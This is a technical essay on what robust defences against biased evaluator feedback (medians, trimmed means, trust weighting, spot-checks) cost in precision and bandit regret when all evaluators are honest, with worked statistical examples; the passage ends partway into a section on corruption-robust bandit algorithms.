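# What defences against biased feedback cost when every evaluator is honest

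## The question and the ways a defence can cost something

Many learning systems improve by using judgements from evaluators, which are people or other models that score the system's outputs, label examples for it, or pick the better of two answers. The system then changes to earn better judgements. Some evaluators flatter, cut corners or push their own interests, and engineers have built defences that limit how much these biased evaluators can influence the result. But a defence also runs when every evaluator is honest, and it may then make learning worse than plain averaging would. The honest-case cost is the performance a system loses, when all its evaluators are honest, by using a defence instead of the best undefended method.

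Suppose ten evaluators score one action on a scale from 0 to 100, and the action is truly worth 60. They report 52, 55, 57, 58, 60, 61, 62, 64, 65 and 66. The mean of these scores is 60. The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth scores in order, is 60.5. A trust-weighted average counts some evaluators for more than others; with a weight of 0.01 on the last evaluator and 0.11 on each of the other nine, it comes to 59.4. Now let the last evaluator report 0 instead of 66. The mean drops to 53.4, the median only to 59 and the weighted average to 58.7, which is the case for having a defence. The honest-case cost concerns the scores with the 66 still in place, over thousands of actions rather than one. (That the mean hits 60 exactly here is luck.)

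### Feedback and the honest environment

Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, write an evaluator's score as a sum of three terms. For evaluator m and action a, leaving out the situation in which the action takes place,

rₘ(a) = R(a) + bₘ(a) + εₘ

Here R(a) is the true reward of the action, bₘ(a) is the evaluator's systematic bias, and εₘ is noise, a random error that averages to zero. In the honest environment, bₘ(a) is zero for every evaluator and action, but the noise remains.

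*Tuned Models of Peer Assessment in MOOCs* (Piech, Do and colleagues, 2013) had earlier applied the same equation to human graders. It modelled the grades that students on large online courses gave one another as the true score of the work, plus the grader's bias, plus noise whose size depends on the grader's reliability. *Better Peer Grading through Bayesian Inference* (2022) describes an ideal grader as having high reliability and zero bias. Honesty in this sense requires only zero bias, so a careless grader whose errors fall evenly on both sides of the true score is honest but not very useful.

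Real differences between honest evaluators, usually called heterogeneity, are harder to classify. If ten people rate how offensive a remark is, each may have a true answer of their own, while the learner has to estimate the average of the ten. A person who faithfully reports their own view is honest, but the gap between that view and the average enters the equation exactly where a bias would, and the learner can't distinguish the two using the scores alone.

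### Regret

Judging how much a defence harms a learner requires a measure of loss. The simplest setting for this is the bandit problem. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) traces the name to American slang for a slot machine; a gambler facing a row of machines must repeatedly choose which one to play. In the basic version, the learner has several actions, each with a fixed average reward that the learner does not know. In each round it picks one action and observes the reward of that action only. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives the example of a news site that chooses an article to show each visitor and observes whether the visitor clicks. The site must try different articles to learn which ones draw clicks (exploration), but each time it shows a dull article, it loses the clicks it would have got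 by showing the best one found so far (exploitation).

Regret is the total reward from always taking the best action, minus the reward the learner got. On average, each choice of an inferior action adds the difference between the best action's average reward and that action's. If two actions have average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, and the learner picks the worse one 80 times in 1,000 rounds, its regret is 80 × 0.1, or 8.

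A learner that depends on evaluators never observes the true reward. Latent regret is the total true reward it loses by not choosing the best action each round, so an experimenter who built the simulation can compute it but the learner cannot. When evaluators are biased, latent regret differs from regret measured in their scores. Ghasemi and Crowley prove that if the feedback favours a wrong action, a learner that does well by its scores loses true reward in almost every round, for as long as it runs. This problem does not arise in the honest environment, because an action's average score equals its true reward. There, any latent regret a defended learner has beyond that of an undefended one is the cost of the defence. If the undefended learner ends with a latent regret of 8 and the defended one with 9, the regret overhead is 1, or 12.5 percent. Both figures are needed to judge the overhead,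 since a large percentage of a tiny regret may not matter.

### Three kinds of defence

Robust aggregation combines the scores so that a limited number of bad ones cannot move the result far. The median does this, and so does the trimmed mean, which sorts the scores, discards a set number at each end and averages the rest. That number, written f̂, is the rule's tolerance level, the number of bad evaluators the designer wants to withstand. With f̂ = 2, the trimmed mean of the ten honest scores above drops 52, 55, 65 and 66 and comes to 60.3. It drops four scores whether or not anybody is lying. Much of the research on such rules comes from distributed training, where many computers, called workers, each compute a proposed change to a shared model from their own data, and a server combines the proposals. Each worker corresponds to an evaluator, and researchers call a worker that may send anything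 "Byzantine".

Trust weighting keeps every evaluator but gives them unequal weights, which change as evidence about each evaluator comes in. That evidence is often agreement with other evaluators. The Dawid–Skene method of 1979, which many such schemes derive from, estimates each annotator's error rate and the true labels together from the labels alone. This approach works badly when most evaluators share a bias.

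Checking compares evaluators' judgements with answers the designer already trusts. In *Removing Bias and Incentivizing Precision in Peer-grading* (2018), the organisers include secret probes among the exam papers each grader receives and use them to estimate that grader's bias and reliability. The probes are secret because the estimate applies to the other papers only if the grader treats both kinds alike.

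Practical systems combine these methods. In *FLTrust* (2020), a defence for distributed training, the server calculates its own change to the model from a small clean dataset of perhaps 100 examples. It then weights each worker by how closely the direction of that worker's proposed change matches its own, and gives zero weight to proposals that point the opposite way. Ghasemi and Crowley's method, Epistemic Source Alignment, likewise sets trust weights, using occasional spot-checks.

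### The insurance premium

Statisticians studied this question long before anyone trained a model on human feedback. Astronomers, surveyors and chemists had used rules for throwing out suspicious measurements for about a century when Anscombe (1960), in *Rejection of Outliers*, objected that everyone who proposed such rules had treated them as significance tests. A chemist who applies a rejection rule every day already knows that bad readings occur and wants protection from them. Anscombe therefore compared a rejection rule to fire insurance and asked what the premium is, how much the policy protects in a fire, and how great the danger of fire is. The premium is the percentage by which the rule raises the variance of the final estimate when every reading is good. Guttman and Smith (1969), in *Investigation of Rules for Dealing With Outliers in Small Samples*, define protection as the fractional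 fall in mean squared error when a bad reading is present. With no bad reading, protection equals minus the premium.

Anscombe also calculated premiums. His main rule finds the reading farthest from the mean, discards it if it lies more than a set number of standard deviations away, and averages the rest. In a large sample, a cut-off of 3.14 standard deviations gives a premium of about 2 percent, and a cut-off of 3.37 gives about 1 percent. Wright had recommended 3.37 in 1884, reasoning that such rare rejections could do little damage. At the 2 percent premium, the rule discards roughly one good reading in 600. The premium is low partly because the rule gives so little protection. A bad reading has to be off by about five standard deviations before the rule works well, and the rule misses an evaluator who biases every score by one standard deviation.

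The regret a defence adds when evaluators are honest matters because it builds up in every round, while an attack may never come. Suppose a defence adds 1 unit of latent regret to a run with honest evaluators and saves 50 units in a run under attack. It lowers average regret if more than about one run in 51 is attacked. If it adds 25 units, the threshold is one run in three, and the designer needs a fairly good idea of how common attacks are. Anscombe thought a householder buying insurance could mostly ignore the equivalent question so long as the premium was small, but he was considering very mild rules.

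*FLTrust* sets an explicit design goal, called fidelity, that the defended system should be as accurate as plain averaging when there is no attack. It states that the median, the trimmed mean and Krum (a rule that picks the one proposal closest to its neighbours) all miss this goal. *FLTrust* is promoting a rival method, so this claim needs supporting measurements, but researchers who propose other methods agree that defences can lose accuracy when there is no attack.

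### Where the cost comes from

Anscombe's premium measures one kind of cost, lost precision. He assumed normally distributed noise around a single true value, so the premium leaves out honest disagreement. He also set aside the expense of computing, which he said would otherwise belong in the premium.

**Lost precision** arises because a defence averages out honest evaluators' noise less well than the mean does. If ten independent evaluators have the same noise variance σ², the variance of their mean is σ²/10. With unequal weights it is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, which is always larger. The weights in the opening example give 0.109σ², as if the learner had 9.2 evaluators instead of ten, so distrusting one honest evaluator out of ten loses little precision. Putting all the weight on one evaluator leaves the full σ². The median loses more precision than mild reweighting does.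 With normal noise and many evaluators, its variance is more than 50% larger than the mean's. In *Robust and Efficient Aggregation for Distributed Learning*, Vlaski, Schroth and colleagues (2022) note that median-type rules need many more participants than the mean to reach the same accuracy when nobody is malicious, and that the field generally accepts this loss in exchange for robustness. They dispute that the loss is necessary and propose a rule meant to avoid most of it. More data can also make up for lost precision. A bandit learner with a noisier estimate still finds the best action, but it needs more trials.

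**Suppressed disagreement** is the loss when a defence treats an honest minority as outliers, and more data may not fix it. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) shows this with simple examples. If an odd number of values are each +1 or −1 with equal chance, their true mean is 0, but their median is always +1 or −1, however many values there are. In another example, a lopsided distribution has a mean of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26, and the gap remains even with infinite data. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) reports the same kind of failure in distributed training, where existing robust rules did not converge when workers held different data, even with no attacker.

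For a bandit learner, the damage can be permanent. Suppose six of ten evaluators give action A a 5 and the other four give it a 10, while all ten give action B a 6. A has the higher mean, 7 to 6, but B has the higher median, 6 to 5, so a learner that goes by medians settles on B and loses one point of average value in every round. This is a loss only if the goal is to maximise the average of the evaluators' views. A designer who cares more about what the typical person thinks might choose the median on purpose. Anscombe noted in a footnote that when a farm or factory process varies by its nature, one has to measure the mean yield, and the median yield is not a substitute.

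Human raters show the same effect. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three common filters for removing careless or cheating annotators. They used two datasets in which opinions legitimately differ, one with 123 people rating harmful language and one with 207 crowdworkers answering a survey. Filtering worked best when it removed fewer than 5 percent of the annotators. Beyond that, every filter moved the average label away from the genuine annotators' average. The filters assume that spammers answer erratically, but most of the real spammers answered much like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer, so the filters often removed dissenters instead. Between 15 and 19 percent of these annotators were spammers, whereas on a panel without any, each removal would take out a genuine opinion. *NUTMEG* (2025) found in simulations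 that standard models of annotator quality can lead a practitioner to mistake systematic disagreement among good annotators for bad annotation.

**Verification cost** is what a system spends on checking feedback against trusted answers, measured in checks, money or lost reward. In the courses that Piech and colleagues studied, each student graded five submissions per assignment, one of which was a hidden check that staff had also graded. Staff had to grade only three to five submissions per assignment for a course of some 3,600 students. The students did more extra work, since a fifth of their grading went to submissions that staff had already graded. A learning agent can also lose reward if it has to take a poor action to test its evaluators on it. Ghasemi and Crowley use "epistemic cost" for the small rise in regret that they attribute to checking evaluators who turn out to be honest.

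### When the cost is negative

The calculations of lost precision assumed that all evaluators are equally accurate. Suppose instead that five of the ten have a noise variance of 1 and the other five a variance of 9. The plain mean then has a variance of 0.5, and weighting each evaluator in inverse proportion to their variance reduces it to 0.18. A trust-weighting scheme that finds these weights is more precise than the plain mean even with no attacker, so its cost relative to the plain mean is negative. The advantage disappears if the baseline is an undefended learner that also weights evaluators by their accuracy. Any claim that a defence has zero or negative cost therefore depends heavily on the baseline.

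In practice the gain from accuracy weights can be small. Piech and colleagues compared their models with the median grade, which the courses had been using. On the first course, the median's typical error (root mean squared) was 7.95 percentage points. Correcting for each grader's bias cut it to 5.42, and adding individual reliabilities cut it only slightly further, to 5.40. On the second course the figures were 6.43, 4.84 and 4.81. Nearly all of the improvement came from correcting bias, which a panel of honest evaluators does not need. But the models typically had only four or five grades to judge each grader's reliability by, and a system that collects thousands of judgements from each evaluator could estimate it far better.

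## Statistical theory: how much precision a robust average gives up

Lost precision is easiest to measure when honest evaluators all judge the same quantity with equal skill, so that each score is the true value plus independent noise of variance σ². If the noise follows the normal distribution (the bell curve), no unbiased estimate has a lower variance than the plain mean, which has no defence against biased scores. A robust average can therefore at most match the mean's precision.

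Statisticians express the loss as efficiency, the variance of the best estimator divided by the variance of the one in use. A rule with an efficiency of 0.8 needs 100 scores to match the precision of the mean with 80. Anscombe's premium equals (1/efficiency) − 1, so an efficiency of 0.8 means a premium of 25 percent.

### The median of a large panel

Suppose n evaluators score one action. On average half of the scores fall below the true value, but the number below varies from panel to panel with a standard deviation of √n/2, just as the number of heads varies in n coin tosses. When √n/2 too many scores fall below, the median has to lie below the true value too, far enough down to pass those extra scores. Near the true value there are about n·f(0) scores per unit of distance, where f(0) is the height of the noise distribution at its centre. The median therefore typically misses by (√n/2)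 / (n·f(0)), and squaring this gives its variance:

Var(median) ≈ 1 / (4n·f(0)²)

For normal noise, f(0) is 1/(σ√(2π)), so the median's variance is (π/2)σ²/n, or 1.571σ²/n. This is 57 percent higher than the mean's variance of σ²/n, which makes the median's efficiency 2/π, or about 0.64. *The Asymptotics of Wide Remedians* (2024) says the median "squanders" about 36.3 percent of its data.

The loss compounds if a system takes medians in layers. The remedian, the subject of that paper, takes the median of each group of scores, then the median of those medians, and so on. Each extra layer multiplies the efficiency by 2/π, so two layers have an efficiency of 0.41 and three have 0.26. A platform with many large teams of evaluators would waste about 60 percent of its honest data if it took the median within each team and then across teams.

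### Ten evaluators

Most panels are small, and the large-sample figure somewhat overstates how much precision they lose by using the median. Park, Kim and Wang (2019), in *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators*, simulated ten million samples of normally distributed scores for each panel size up to 100. With ten evaluators and a noise variance of 1, the mean has a variance of 0.100 and the median 0.138, an efficiency of 0.72. The median of ten honest evaluators is therefore about as precise as the mean of seven. A median needs sixteen evaluators to match the mean of ten, because with fifteen its variance is still 0.102.

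The median is more efficient with an even number of evaluators than with one more or one fewer, because it then averages the two middle scores and so uses slightly more of the data. A panel of ten therefore gives higher efficiency than a panel of nine (0.67) or eleven (0.66). Adding an eleventh honest evaluator to a panel of ten lowers the median's variance only from 0.138 to 0.137, though it raises the number of wild scores the median can withstand from four to five.

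The trimmed mean's variance follows from standard tables of ordered normal scores. Let S be the sum of all ten scores, which has a variance of 10. Dropping one score at each end leaves S minus the lowest and the highest. Under normal noise every ordered score has a covariance of exactly 1 with S. The lowest and the highest each have a variance of 0.344, and their covariance with each other is 0.027. The variance of the remaining sum is then

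10 − 2 × 2 + 2 × (0.344 + 0.027) = 6.742

Dividing by 8², because the rule averages eight scores, gives a variance of 0.105 and an efficiency of 0.95. The rule drops a fifth of the scores but loses only a twentieth of the precision, because it still uses the fact that the two dropped scores were the lowest and the highest. Each further pair trimmed increases the variance by more than the last. Trimming two scores from each end gives 0.113, and trimming three gives 0.124. Trimming four leaves the median, for which the calculation matches the simulated value of 0.138.

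The Hodges–Lehmann estimator, introduced in 1963, loses less precision. It averages every pair of scores and takes the median of those averages. With ten evaluators, there are 45 pairs. Its large-sample efficiency under normal noise is 3/π, or about 0.955, and Park and colleagues find 0.94 for a panel of ten. A variant that also pairs each score with itself has an efficiency of 0.93 and withstands one more bad score.

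| Rule, ten honest evaluators | Wild scores it withstands | Variance | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0.100 | 1.00 |
| Trimmed mean, one from each end | 1 | 0.105 | 0.95 |
| Trimmed mean, two from each end | 2 | 0.113 | 0.88 |
| Hodges–Lehmann, distinct pairs | 2 | 0.106 | 0.94 |
| Trimmed mean, three from each end | 3 | 0.124 | 0.81 |
| Hodges–Lehmann, with self-pairs | 3 | 0.107 | 0.93 |
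| Median | 4 | 0.138 | 0.72 |

The Hodges–Lehmann estimator gives up little precision in this table partly because it protects less against bad scores. Here, "withstands" means only that the bad scores cannot move the result arbitrarily far. On a large panel where a fifth of the evaluators report absurdly high values, the median rises by 0.32 standard deviations of the noise, a trimmed mean that drops a fifth of the scores from each end rises by 0.42, and the Hodges–Lehmann estimator rises by 0.55.

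With four evaluators, the version that uses distinct pairs is exactly the mean, so it has an efficiency of 1 but gives no protection against biased feedback. A designer who tested it on four honest evaluators would measure no loss of precision and might judge it a good defence.

The trimmed mean's loss of precision shrinks as the panel grows if the rule drops a fixed number of scores, but not if it drops a fixed share. *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (2025) shows that a rule which drops a fixed number becomes fully efficient in the limit. Dropping one score from each end raises the variance by 5.3 percent with ten evaluators and by about a third of one percent with a hundred. Dropping a tenth from each end raises it by about 6 percent however many evaluators there are. A designer can therefore guard against two or three dishonest evaluators in a large panel with almost no loss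 of precision, but guarding against a corrupt tenth of the panel reduces precision at any size.

### Choosing the premium first

In 1964 Huber proposed limiting the influence of distant scores instead of dropping them. The mean is the value at which the deviations above and below it cancel out. Huber's estimate is the value at which they cancel out after every deviation larger than k standard deviations is clipped to that limit. For the ten honest scores from the opening example, taking the standard deviation of the noise as 4.5 points and k = 1.345, the limit is about 6 points. Huber's estimate is then 60.2, compared with a mean of 60. If the last evaluator reports 0 instead of 66, the mean falls to 53.4 and Huber's estimate only to 58.7.

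The constant k sets the premium. When k is very large, nothing is clipped and the estimator is the mean. As k approaches zero, only the direction of each deviation counts and the estimator becomes the median. In between, its large-sample variance is σ²/n times the average squared clipped deviation (in units of σ²), divided by the square of the share of scores that are not clipped. For normal noise, this gives a premium of 1 percent at k = 2, 11 percent at k = 1 and 26 percent at k = 0.5. The usual choice, k = 1.345, gives 95 percent efficiency (*Enveloped Huber Regression*, 2020), a premium of about 5 percent. At that setting, the rule clips about 18 percent of honest scores. The premium stays small because a clipped score still counts as high or low. Anscombe's rule discards scores entirely, so its premium reaches 2 percent when it discards only one good reading in 600.

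*Template Matching and Change Point Detection by M-estimation* (2020) finds that, under normal noise, the variance of Huber's estimator exceeds that of the mean for every value of the tuning constant and only approaches it as the constant grows. The designer therefore has to choose how much precision to give up. *Huber means on Riemannian manifolds* (2024), which extends the estimator to data on curved spaces, recommends the smallest constant that still keeps 95 percent efficiency, because this gives the most protection for that loss of precision. Guttman and Smith also started from the acceptable loss (the "premium") in 1969, then solved for the cut-off that produced it. One of the rules they compared pulls a suspicious reading back to the cut-off instead of deleting it, much as Huber's does.

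In practice the designer does not know the noise level and has to estimate it from the same scores. The common method takes the median distance of the scores from their centre and scales it up to match a standard deviation. In simulations by Park and colleagues, this estimate was on average about 9 percent too low for a panel of ten and about 18 percent too low for a panel of five. Clipping then starts closer to the centre than the designer intended, and the robust average loses slightly more precision than the nominal 5 percent. A correction factor removes the average error, and a system that collects many scores from the same evaluators can pool them for a much steadier estimate.

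A robust average can also be more sensitive than the mean to small changes in the data, which honest evaluators make all the time as they round, hesitate and drift. *Optimal tradeoffs between variance and sensitivity, via Hellinger-Kantorovich geometry* (2026) measures this sensitivity for Huber's family. The mean has a sensitivity of 1. The figure rises as k shrinks and grows without limit as the estimator approaches the median, because the median depends entirely on the one or two scores in the middle. If the middle evaluator of eleven rounds 61 to 60, the median can move by the full point, while the mean moves by an eleventh of a point.

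### When the robust average is the more precise one

All of these figures for lost precision assume normal noise. *Template Matching and Change Point Detection by M-estimation* calls the usual argument that the mean is the ideal and Huber's estimator a compromise "in general flimsy", because it amounts to assuming that the noise is normal.

The median's variance formula implies that the median has a lower variance than the mean whenever f(0) is greater than 1/(2σ), that is, when the noise distribution has a tall centre relative to its spread. Distributions with heavy tails, in which large errors are more common than under the bell curve, have this shape. For the Laplace distribution, which falls off exponentially on both sides of a sharp peak, the median's variance is half the mean's.

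Honest panels can produce such noise through ordinary lapses in attention. Suppose that nine judgements in ten are careful, with a standard deviation of 1, and the tenth is made when the evaluator is tired or distracted, with a standard deviation of 3. Neither kind is biased. The variance per score is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.80 for the mean and also 1.80 for the median, so a tenth of mildly careless judgements is enough to remove the median's disadvantage. Huber's estimator, clipping at 1.345 times the careful standard deviation, has a variance of about 1.30. If the careless judgements have a standard deviation of 5, the mean's variance rises to 3.40 and the median's only to 1.86. Weighting evaluators by their accuracy would not give the same protection if everyone were careless equally often, because accuracy would vary between judgements rather than between people.

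The manual for the Statistics Toolbox software package (2005) states that the trimmed mean is less efficient than the average if all the data come from the same distribution. This is true for normal data but not for the mixture of careful and careless judgements, where some trimming helps even though every score comes from the same distribution.

Noise can also have lighter tails than a normal distribution, and then using the median gives up more than 36 percent of the data. If honest scores are spread evenly over a range, the median's variance in a large panel is three times the mean's, an efficiency of 0.33. Rating scales with a fixed top and bottom may push scores towards this shape. The median can do even worse when honest scores fall into two camps, but then the evaluators hold different views, which is a separate problem that more data may not solve.

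The figure of 0.64 is a reference point, and the value for a real panel can be higher or lower. A designer should look at the distribution of honest errors before quoting it. If the errors are lopsided, the median and the mean estimate different quantities, so comparing their variances is not enough.

### Honest experts who know different things

The plain mean also has a weakness unrelated to the shape of the noise. Evaluators may report probabilities, such as the chance that an answer is correct, and each may have seen different evidence. *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two weather forecasters who both know that it rains on 30 percent of days. Each then receives a separate signal and reports 10 percent after a low one and 50 percent after a high one. If both report 50 percent, the average is 50 percent, but the correct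 answer is 70 percent. The odds of rain start at 3 to 7, and each high signal multiplies them by 7/3, since one high signal brings a forecaster to even odds. Two high signals therefore bring the odds to 7 to 3. The average is too low because it counts the shared background knowledge in full but dilutes the two separate pieces of evidence.

An aggregator that knew the background rate could do this sum, but it usually knows neither the rate nor how good each forecaster's evidence is. Guo and colleagues therefore search for the rule with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the expected squared gap between the rule's answer and that of an all-knowing aggregator. For two forecasters whose evidence is independent once the true outcome is fixed, simple averaging has a worst-case regret of 0.0625. This occurs, for example, when the background rate is 50 percent, one forecaster knows the outcome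 for certain, and the other knows nothing. The average is then 0.75 when it should be 1, or 0.25 when it should be 0, so the squared gap is 0.25², or 0.0625. An earlier formula by other researchers reduced the worst-case regret to 0.0250. Guo and colleagues' rule reduces it to 0.0226, and no rule can get below about 0.0225.

These forecasters are always truthful. "Robust" here means that the rule performs tolerably whatever information they have, with no guarantee if they lie. Guo and colleagues leave biased or irrational forecasters to future work. Their rule behaves quite unlike a median or a trimmed mean. When both forecasters report 0.9, it gives a value above 0.9, and when only one is nearly certain, it follows that forecaster. On a larger panel, a trimmed mean would discard such a report as an outlier.

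The honest-case cost is measured against the best undefended method, so if honest evaluators hold separate evidence, a median that merely ties with the mean may still be much less accurate than the panel's reports could support. Guo and colleagues also tried rules that limit how fast the answer may change as a report changes, which protects against small errors in the reports. A strict limit raised the worst-case regret to around 0.024, still well below that of simple averaging. All these figures are worst-case values for two forecasters, in squared probability, so they can't be used to estimate the typical loss for a panel of ten or a bandit learner's regret.

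Averaging can be the right benchmark under other assumptions. Guo and Kong (2025), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, consider equally accurate experts who report only a high or a low signal, and an aggregator who does not know how closely those signals are linked. If the loss is absolute error and all the experts are truthful, simple averaging has the smallest worst-case regret. If up to k experts may lie, and the share of liars γ is small enough, the best rule is the trimmed mean that drops k reports from each end. Its worst-case regret exceeds the honest level by an amount of order γ/(1 − 2γ). This term is 0.125 for one liar in ten and 0.333 for two, so guarding against the second liar adds more to it than guarding against the first. For squared error, the optimal rule for truthful experts is not the limit of the optimal rule for panels with liars as γ goes to zero, so a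 designer cannot obtain it by lowering the tolerance level to zero.

### Keeping the protection without the premium

Much of the theory of robust distributed learning asks a coarser question than how large the premium is. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, observed that a server which always outputs zero is perfectly immune to bad workers and perfectly useless, and asked how accurate a robust method can be. With m workers, n data points on each and a share α of bad workers, they showed that for a standard class of problems no method can have an error below the order of

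α/√n + 1/√(nm)

The trimmed mean attains this rate. When α is zero, the rate reduces to 1/√(nm), the usual rate for averaging all the data. Earlier analyses of median methods had guaranteed only 1/√n even with no bad workers, which is the rate from one honest worker's data alone.

For the median, Yin and colleagues prove an error bound with an extra term of order 1/n, where n is the number of data points each worker holds. This term remains even when every worker is honest, because an average of n skewed data points is still slightly skewed. The median of many such averages therefore settles slightly to one side of the true mean, and adding workers does not correct this. With 1,000 honest workers holding 100 data points each, and ignoring constants, the usual error is about 0.003 and the extra term is 0.01. With ten such workers, the usual error is about 0.03 and the extra term is still 0.01,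 so it matters much less.

Results of this kind ignore constant factors, and under normal noise the extra data a robust average needs to match the mean's precision is only a constant factor. A rule that needs 57 percent more honest data than the mean can still be "order-optimal". The 2018 rates therefore show how error shrinks as data accumulate, but they cannot distinguish a defence that needs little extra data from one that needs much more.

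Vlaski and colleagues tried to reduce the constant itself. Their method, MM-estimation, first estimates the centre and spread of the proposals with a median and a median distance, which tolerate almost 50 percent of bad agents but are imprecise. To regain efficiency, it then computes a weighted average in which an agent's weight falls smoothly from full at the centre to zero beyond a cut-off. Statisticians usually tune this second step to 95 percent efficiency under normal noise, the same target as for Huber's estimator, so the method reduces the loss of precision but doesn't eliminate it. Its advantage over Huber's estimator is that a wildly wrong agent has no influence, rather than a limited one.

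The test used 32 agents that jointly estimated ten numbers from noisy data, and Vlaski and colleagues report that the method performed on a par with averaging when no agent misbehaved. That fits the theory, but the results are too coarse to confirm an increase in variance of a few percent. They appear as colour maps on a scale covering twelve powers of ten, on which even the median's 57 percent increase would be hard to see. The accompanying theorem does not measure the increase either, since it assumes that honest agents keep approximately their full weight.

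More recent work studies heavy-tailed noise. A median-of-means estimator splits the scores into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. With many groups, the plain version has the median's efficiency of 0.64. *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* describes refined versions whose error bounds come close to the best possible constant, but notes that the trimmed mean is easier to compute. The paper's own results show that the trimmed mean's errors follow the normal curve closely, even far out in the tails, although the noise may be far from normal. Designers can therefore attach confidence intervals to the trimmed mean almost as they would to an ordinary mean.

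Such an estimator does not adapt entirely by itself, because any rule with this kind of guarantee must depend on how rare the designer wants large errors to be. A stricter demand means trimming more scores. Some of the constants in the 2025 bounds are also too large for practical use. Ten scores carry little information about whether their noise has heavy tails, so a rule that sets its trimming from one small panel will often trim too much or too little. A learning system that receives feedback from the same evaluators thousands of times can use their past errors to set the amount of trimming or clipping before the next action comes up.

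## Regret theory: what protection costs a learner over time

### From variance to regret

A noisier average costs a bandit learner extra trials of each inferior action. Suppose such an action is worth Δ less than the best one, and each trial yields a score with normally distributed noise of variance σ². After n trials, the chance that the action still looks as good as the best one is roughly exp(−nΔ²/2σ²). In a run of T rounds the learner wants this chance down to about 1/T, because settling on the wrong action could cost it most of the run. That takes 2σ² ln T / Δ² trials, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each trial loses Δ, so the regret from that action is about

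2σ² ln T / Δ

Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that no learner that copes with every problem of this kind can do better in the long run, and some algorithms match the bound. For yes-or-no rewards that are "yes" about half the time, the variance is 1/4 and the formula becomes ln T / (2Δ), which is the version Zimmert and Seldin (2018) use in *Tsallis-INF*.

Regret here is proportional to the variance, so using an average with efficiency e multiplies the regret by 1/e. The percentage increase in regret therefore equals Anscombe's premium.

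In one example, a learner chooses among ten actions over 5,000 rounds, and one action is better than each of the others by 0.5. Ten honest evaluators score each choice with a noise variance of 1. The mean of their scores has a variance of 0.1, so the learner needs to try each inferior action about 6.8 times. This adds 3.4 units of regret per inferior action, or about 31 for all nine. Using the median instead, which has an efficiency of 0.72, raises the total to about 43. A trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest scores gives about 32.

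These figures come from an asymptotic formula, which describes how regret grows with ln T over a very long run. It omits terms that become negligible in such a run but still matter with seven trials per action. For example, any learner has to try each action at least once, which adds 4.5 units of regret for the nine inferior actions whichever average it uses. The 31 and the 43 are therefore rough estimates, and the percentage gap between them may be smaller in a real run.

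The median's extra regret grows slowly with time. In a run ten times as long, regret is about 39 with the mean and about 54 with the median, so the difference rises only from 12 to 15. The difference depends much more on how close the actions are. With a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.5, regret over 5,000 rounds is about 153 with the mean and about 213 with the median. The difference does not keep growing as the gap shrinks, because a learner that confuses two nearly equal actions loses very little. At the gap that produces the most regret for a run of a given length, regret is proportional to σ rather than σ², so the median adds about 18 percent instead of nearly 40.

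The overhead also shrinks if the learner cannot assume that the noise is normal. Ito, Tsuchiya and Honda (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithm with Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds*, consider rewards that can have any distribution between 0 and 1. The lowest achievable regret per inferior action is then roughly ln T times

2σ²/Δ + ½ ln(1 + σ²/Δ) + 1

The final 1 stays however precise the scores are, because an action with steady, mediocre scores might still have a rare, very high one. If the panel's average has a variance of 0.01 and the gap is 0.05, the expression equals 1.49. If a median raises the variance by 38 percent, the expression rises to 1.67, an overhead of only 12 percent.

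### How a standard test can hide the difference

UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm, is an obvious choice of learner for an experiment measuring this overhead. In each round it adds a bonus to every action's average score and plays the action with the highest total. The bonus is √2 × √(ln t / n), where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times the learner has played that action, so the learner returns to actions it has rarely tried.

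UCB1 stops playing an inferior action once the bonus has shrunk to about the size of the gap. With a gap of 0.5 and 5,000 rounds, this happens when 2 × 8.52 / n equals 0.25, or after about 68 plays. Nine inferior actions at 68 plays each, losing 0.5 a time, give a regret of about 307. (The calculation ignores the best action's own small bonus. Counting it reduces the plays to about 54 and the regret to about 243.)

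This sum does not include the noise variance. After 68 plays, the typical error of an action's average score is 0.038 if the panel reports its mean and 0.045 if it reports its median, both much smaller than 0.5. An experimenter would measure a regret of around 300 either way and could conclude that using the median does not increase regret, although in a well-tuned learner it would have added about 12 to a regret of 31.

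UCB1's bonus is too large because its constant, √2, suits scores with a variance of 1, and a panel of ten cuts the variance to 0.1. UCB1 therefore loses most of the benefit of asking ten people. Setting the constant to √(2σ²), which is 0.45 for the mean and 0.53 for the median, would make the difference between the two visible.

Giving both learners the constant that suits the mean would cause the opposite error. The median-based learner would then explore too little for its noise, and in occasional runs it would settle early on an inferior action. Such a run can lose up to 2,500 units. One in every hundred runs would add about 25 units to the average loss, twice the overhead the test was meant to measure.

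### Learners that expect corruption

So far an ordinary learner has relied on the average for protection, but the learner can also provide protection itself. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) introduced a model in which an adversary alters some of the rewards the learner observes, for instance through click fraud or fake reviews. The corruption C is the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change the adversary makes to any action's reward in that round. With rewards between 0 and 1, C = 100 is enough to falsify 100 rounds completely. In the honest environment, C is zero.

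The starting point is an undefended method called active arm elimination. It plays the remaining actions in rotation, keeps a confidence interval around each one's average reward, and permanently drops an action when its interval lies entirely below another's. An adversary can get the best action dropped by corrupting only on the order of log T early rounds.

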